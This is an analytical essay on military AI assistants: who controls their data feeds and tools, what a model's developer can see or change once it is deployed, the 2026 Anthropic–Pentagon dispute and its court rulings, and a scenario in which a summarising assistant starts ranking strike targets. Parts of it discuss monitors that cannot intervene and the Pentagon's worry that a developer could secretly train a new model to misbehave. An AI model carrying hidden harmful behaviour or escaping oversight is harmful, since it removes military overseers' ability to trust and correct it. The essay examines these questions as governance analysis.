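Supporters of narrow access worry about secrecy, mistakes and accountability. Wallin is concerned that sensitive information will reach the wrong people unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on agents is mostly about limiting mistakes and misuse, and Gabriele Chiulli's memo on NGC2 was partly about accountability. Even Palantir, which has a commercial interest in connecting as much data as possible, argues in a white paper on privacy that data integration should come with strong security and privacy controls.

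Some of this disagreement comes from confusing the decision to connect data to a platform with the decision to let a particular assistant query it. An army can connect its depots, shipments and threat reports to the same platform without letting every assistant query all of them. The case against separate systems mostly supports connecting the data. It gives much less support for granting a particular assistant broad access, which needs its own justification. A commander who wants the fuel assistant to read intercepted messages should be able to explain how they would improve its work.

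People who favor narrow access also have to justify their restrictions, because withholding a warning can get people killed too. The seven-day rule helps because it requires anyone who refuses access to give a reason. A fairer version would require an equally short written reason for each release to an agent, naming the feed, the task and the person who approved it. That would take the data owner a few minutes, and the brigade would know whom to ask if its fuel assistant opened a report about informants.

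## What say the model's developer has

The company that trained the model behind the brigade's fuel assistant employs none of the people who decide what the assistant can read or do. The company can influence military use in five ways: it can write terms into a contract, choose whether to supply a model, train the model to decline certain requests, learn how customers use it, and change or withdraw it. Most of these concern what the military uses the model for. They give the developer very little say over which feeds a sergeant connects to an assistant or which actions the assistant can request.

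Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on military use of Claude, and both had to tell judges what Anthropic could see, alter or stop once the military had the model.

### How far each kind of influence reaches

When an army uses a model through an integrator's platform, the developer's terms may bind the integrator first. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Anthropic's usage policy, which the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to. The judge called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

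The policy ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits apply to use, but they also affect which data and tools a model can have. A brigade could hardly connect an entire American city's phone records to an assistant, or let a model fire missiles by itself, without breaching them. But the fuel assistant could be given informants' names and the power to reroute tankers without breaching either limit. A developer could write narrower terms, such as a ban on its model calling any tool that releases a weapon. An integrator could check compliance with that ban in the platform's settings, which would be much harder for a term as broad as "surveillance".

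A developer chooses whether to supply a model before anyone builds an assistant with it, so the choice covers all later uses. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Developers largely lose this choice when they release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Palantir, for example, hosts versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS itself.

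The developer's training still affects how a model responds to a user's request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the District Court, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. Training can also remove refusals. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company trained Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, to handle classified material that the commercial version might decline to work with.

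A trained refusal doesn't depend on the developer watching, but the model can react only to the text it receives. It might decline to choose which of ten people to kill and still sort ten rows of a table by a column called "priority". (Content filters that a customer can adjust are a separate question.)

Developers learn little about how customers use their models. Palantir says that employees of the outside companies that host models for AIP cannot see customers' prompts or the models' answers. The host is often a cloud company rather than the developer, since Palantir offers Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic.

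An army has good reason to hide from Anthropic's staff how much diesel a brigade has, but the same secrecy would also keep them from noticing if an assistant built for depots started reading informants' reports. Palantir's statement covers its commercial product, and the court record describes much the same arrangement for the military. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

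A developer mostly loses the power to change a model once the military starts using it. Anthropic gave the District Court unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test the new model before it replaces the old one. These limits apply to models on the Pentagon's systems, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers could presumably stop answering requests.

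| Influence | Over permitted uses | Over data sources and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Can forbid a use, but the developer may be unable to enforce this | Only if the terms name them or a forbidden use depends on them |
| Choice to supply | All or nothing, unless the contract sets limits | None over later settings |
| Training | Can make the model decline some requests | Can make the model decline to use a tool if the text shows what the tool is for |
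| Knowledge of use | Very little on classified systems | Very little |
| Power to change or withdraw | Mostly through the next model or contract | None over settings |

### The terms for classified work

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work were looser than its commercial ones. According to the District Court, they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

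The Pentagon wanted no such exceptions. In autumn 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, it asked Anthropic to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January AI strategy then required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

That rule is the best guide to what OpenAI, Google and xAI have accepted, because fewer details of their contracts have come out in court. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power". *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says that the Pentagon's later deals with other AI firms appear to give it more control over how it uses their models, and links to a report on a classified deal with Google.

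One hint of a technical limit is a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. The memo is weak evidence about how well any such layer works, because Amodei was writing about a rival that had just announced a Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic lost its own.

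A contract that allows any lawful use would also leave the choice of data and tools to the military, even if it mentions neither. Suppose the brigade connects intercepted radio messages to its fuel assistant. If that use is lawful, the developer has no contractual ground to object. The developer could still warn that the model often misreads transcripts, but the brigade would be free to ignore the warning.

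### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

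The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic received formal designations under two laws on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

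Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designations. Under the department's rules, the intelligence under secretary should have assessed the risk. The memo's main claims about Anthropic's technical powers did not last long in court.

| | Pentagon's memo, March 2026 | Anthropic's evidence | Pentagon's later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | The model could contain hidden backdoors | The company can't see prompts or directly observe use | No longer disputed that Anthropic lacks access |
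| Alter | Anthropic could change the model during an operation | A deployed model is static, and the Pentagon tests any replacement | Anthropic could hide harmful changes in a new version |
| Stop | Anthropic could disable the model during an operation | The company can't shut it down | Offered no evidence that it could |

The revised worry, that a developer could secretly train a new model to misbehave, is harder to dismiss. Nobody can read a model's intentions (if it has any) from its billions of numbers, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. But the Pentagon conceded that this is true of any such model, so the worry applies to OpenAI and Google too. The difference, on the Pentagon's account, was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

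On 27 August the District Court found that this distrust did not justify the designation under the first law. It ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also ruled that an open argument over contract terms was not the covert sabotage the law is meant to prevent, though the Pentagon remained free to buy from another company.

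The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, produced the opposite result. On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld Claude's exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk. According to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. It was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during a war for the sake of "a single private company".

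On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

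Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not give it any say over the military's settings. The August ruling protects a developer from punishment for publicly criticising the government's terms. It doesn't oblige the Pentagon to accept the developer's terms, keep using its model or tell the developer which tools the model can call.

### Who should decide

Behind the lawsuit is a disagreement about who should decide what a military does with a model. The Pentagon's argument goes roughly like this:

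1. Elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, are responsible for how the military fights.
2. A company that forbids a lawful use takes over part of that decision without answering to voters.
3. Soldiers can't rely on a tool if its supplier may object to how they use it.

A developer should therefore allow every lawful use or not sell to the military at all. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that results when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over its lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

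Someone who accepts that elected leaders are responsible can still doubt that "lawful" is a sufficient limit. Amodei argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, if analysts may lawfully look up single records that the government has bought about Americans, a model could combine millions of those records into profiles that no analyst would have had time to compile. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should change the law, but the gap in the law remains while Congress decides, and a company that sees the gap has to choose whether to help fill it.

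The claim that a developer's refusal takes over a military decision is stronger when the military has no other supplier. If four companies offer similar models and one won't allow a certain use, officers can switch to another company's model. If only one model runs on the classified network, its developer's refusal is much closer to a veto.

The best evidence for the worry about reliability is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He declared that Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in operations, and the District Court treated the remark as an offer to permit exceptions. Allowing exceptions is more generous than a flat ban, but an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer a call. The model would have kept working if the officer hadn't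 called, though, and Anthropic could have complained of a breach of contract later if it had found out.

Even if all three premises are right, they show only that the Pentagon should buy from a more accommodating supplier, not that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product. Anthropic points out that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The argument on the developer's side has a different starting point:

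1. A developer knows from training and testing where its model fails.
2. Some military uses go beyond what the model can do reliably, and mistakes in them can kill people.
3. A company may refuse to sell its product for a use it believes is unsafe.

In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it did not mean to second-guess how the Pentagon ran its operations.

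But a developer knows the model and not the whole system. How well an assistant ranks enemy vehicles also depends on the images it receives, the function that scores them and the time an officer has to check the result. Anthropic can't see any of this on a classified network. The Pentagon tests each model with prompts that imitate real work, so it may well know more than Anthropic about a particular use. Those tests take place before approval, so the Pentagon may know less about how the model behaves after a builder changes the tools.

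The reliability argument also supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare better than its limit on mass surveillance. If Claude makes too many mistakes to select targets alone, the warfare limit should relax as the model improves, and Anthropic ought to be able to name the test result that would justify relaxing it. Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended, but a model that never made such mistakes would make mass surveillance easier. The surveillance limit rests mainly on a moral judgement, about which a developer has no special expertise.

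Few people deny that a company may refuse to sell. Thayer says a company may "decline its business" with the government. This becomes difficult in practice because four developers could each refuse something different. Unless the platform enforced those differences, an officer would have to remember that one model is allowed to rank vehicles and another is not.

The Pentagon could accept much of the developer's argument and still keep the final decision. It could ask each developer to list in writing the tasks its model does badly, and require a named official to respond to each warning. The two sides probably can't agree on tasks that a model does well but its developer considers wrong. In those cases, the sensible outcome is for the Pentagon to choose another supplier and for Anthropic to help with the change, an arrangement Amodei repeatedly offered before the designation.

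### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most advanced) on the Pentagon's classified systems. It listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. A supplier in that position seems to have a lot of leverage.

It lasted for months at most. On 20 March, Marine Corps colonel Arlon Smith said the service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By 10 September, Michael was telling reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", along with about 90% of classified work overall (Vincent). The Pentagon was slightly behind schedule, having given itself 180 days from early March.

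Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, which gave him a strong motive to say so. Six weeks later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but two of the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March. Neither account compares the models on the same military tasks.

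The change was possible in large part because of the platform. Palantir offers models from rival developers. At Impact Level 5, for example, a government customer can get GPT-5.6 Terra through Microsoft's cloud and an experimental version of Grok 4.6 through Amazon's. If the brigade switches its fuel assistant from Claude to ChatGPT, the Ontology, the markings and the "Reroute shipment" action stay in place. A builder has to test the assistant again, but that is far less work than describing every depot and shipment to a new platform.

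The permissions outlast the model they were set up for. If Anthropic had persuaded the brigade not to give Claude a particular tool, that restriction could have ended when another developer's model replaced Claude, unless that developer asked for it too.

One developer's refusal can therefore delay a military and perhaps leave it with a somewhat worse model, but it is unlikely to prevent a use that other developers allow. Several developers refusing together might prevent it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers' models are now on GenAI.mil. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model.

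A developer with a much better model might recover some leverage. According to the District Court, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April, a month after the designation. News outlets soon reported that the NSA had begun deploying it, and White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos that month. The government was apparently willing to deal with a company it had labelled a security risk when it wanted the company's model badly enough.

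The integrator has a stronger position than any developer. Toh and Mullins say that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, but the Marine Corps calls it government-owned. Either way, replacing Palantir would mean moving the connections to all those data sources and the rules about who may see them. A developer that wants a say over data and tools might do better to negotiate with the integrator, which can see the settings, than to add another clause about permitted uses. But Palantir would have little reason to restrict a customer on one supplier's behalf when it has several others.

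### A summarising model that starts to rank targets

Suppose the brigade's intelligence section has an assistant that summarises reports on enemy vehicles. The developer supplied the model knowing that customers would use it to analyse intelligence. Months later a builder adds a function called "rank by priority", which scores each vehicle by type, position and distance from friendly troops. The assistant now gives officers a ranked list of vehicles to strike, though an officer still approves every strike.

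A contract that permits any lawful use would allow this if the strikes were lawful. Anthropic's stricter terms would probably have allowed it too, since they permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and a person still decides whether to fire. The platform's administrator accepted the developer's terms when enabling the model, and adding a tool doesn't require anyone to accept them again.

Training is unlikely to stop it either. The model receives a table of vehicles, a description of a scoring function and a request to rank the results, which looks much like a request to rank depots by spare fuel. If the description mentioned air strikes, a commercial model might refuse, but a version trained for national security customers might reasonably comply.

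| Person | Would they know? | What could they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Yes | Leave the function out |
| Officer using the list | Yes, though perhaps not how the scoring works | Ignore the list or report a concern |
| Owner of the vehicle reports | Only if the function needs new access | Refuse that access |
| Platform administrator | Only by reviewing the assistant's tools | Disable the model or ask for changes |
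| Official who authorised the system | Only if the authorisation requires a report | Suspend the system or add a condition |
| Integrator's staff | Possibly, if they help to run the platform | Raise it with the customer |
| Developer | Probably not | Ask questions, warn about errors, or decline to supply the next model |

The builder and the officers are the most likely to know, but they are also the people who wanted the list. The authorising official can stop it but might hear about it only after something has gone wrong.

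The developer would probably find out only by chance how its model was being used. In a similar case before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. Amodei then confirmed that Anthropic had no objection, and the District Court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Michael's memo still counted the question as evidence of hostility. Another developer that heard a rumour that its model was being used to rank targets might reasonably decide not to ask about it.

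This silence could also be dangerous for the brigade. The developer might know, for instance, that its model tends to favour the first few items in a long table. That bias would do little harm in a summary but could put the wrong vehicle at the top of a list of targets. Nobody in the brigade would think to ask about it if they believed they had only added a sorting function.

A notice requirement would help. The military could keep a short list of sensitive kinds of tool, such as those that rank targets or task weapons, and have the platform alert the authorising official whenever a builder gives one to a model. The tool's author would have to declare what it does, because a name like "rank by priority" doesn't show what is being ranked. The official could then pause the tool until someone had tested the model on that task.

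The developer could receive a much less detailed notice and learn only that its model now helps to rank targets. It would not need to know the location, the data or the name of the unit. The Pentagon might object that even this reveals something about operations and invites a company to interfere. That is a reasonable concern, but the notice would not give the developer a veto. The developer could say that the model handles long tables badly, and the official would decide whether the brigade could go on using the list.
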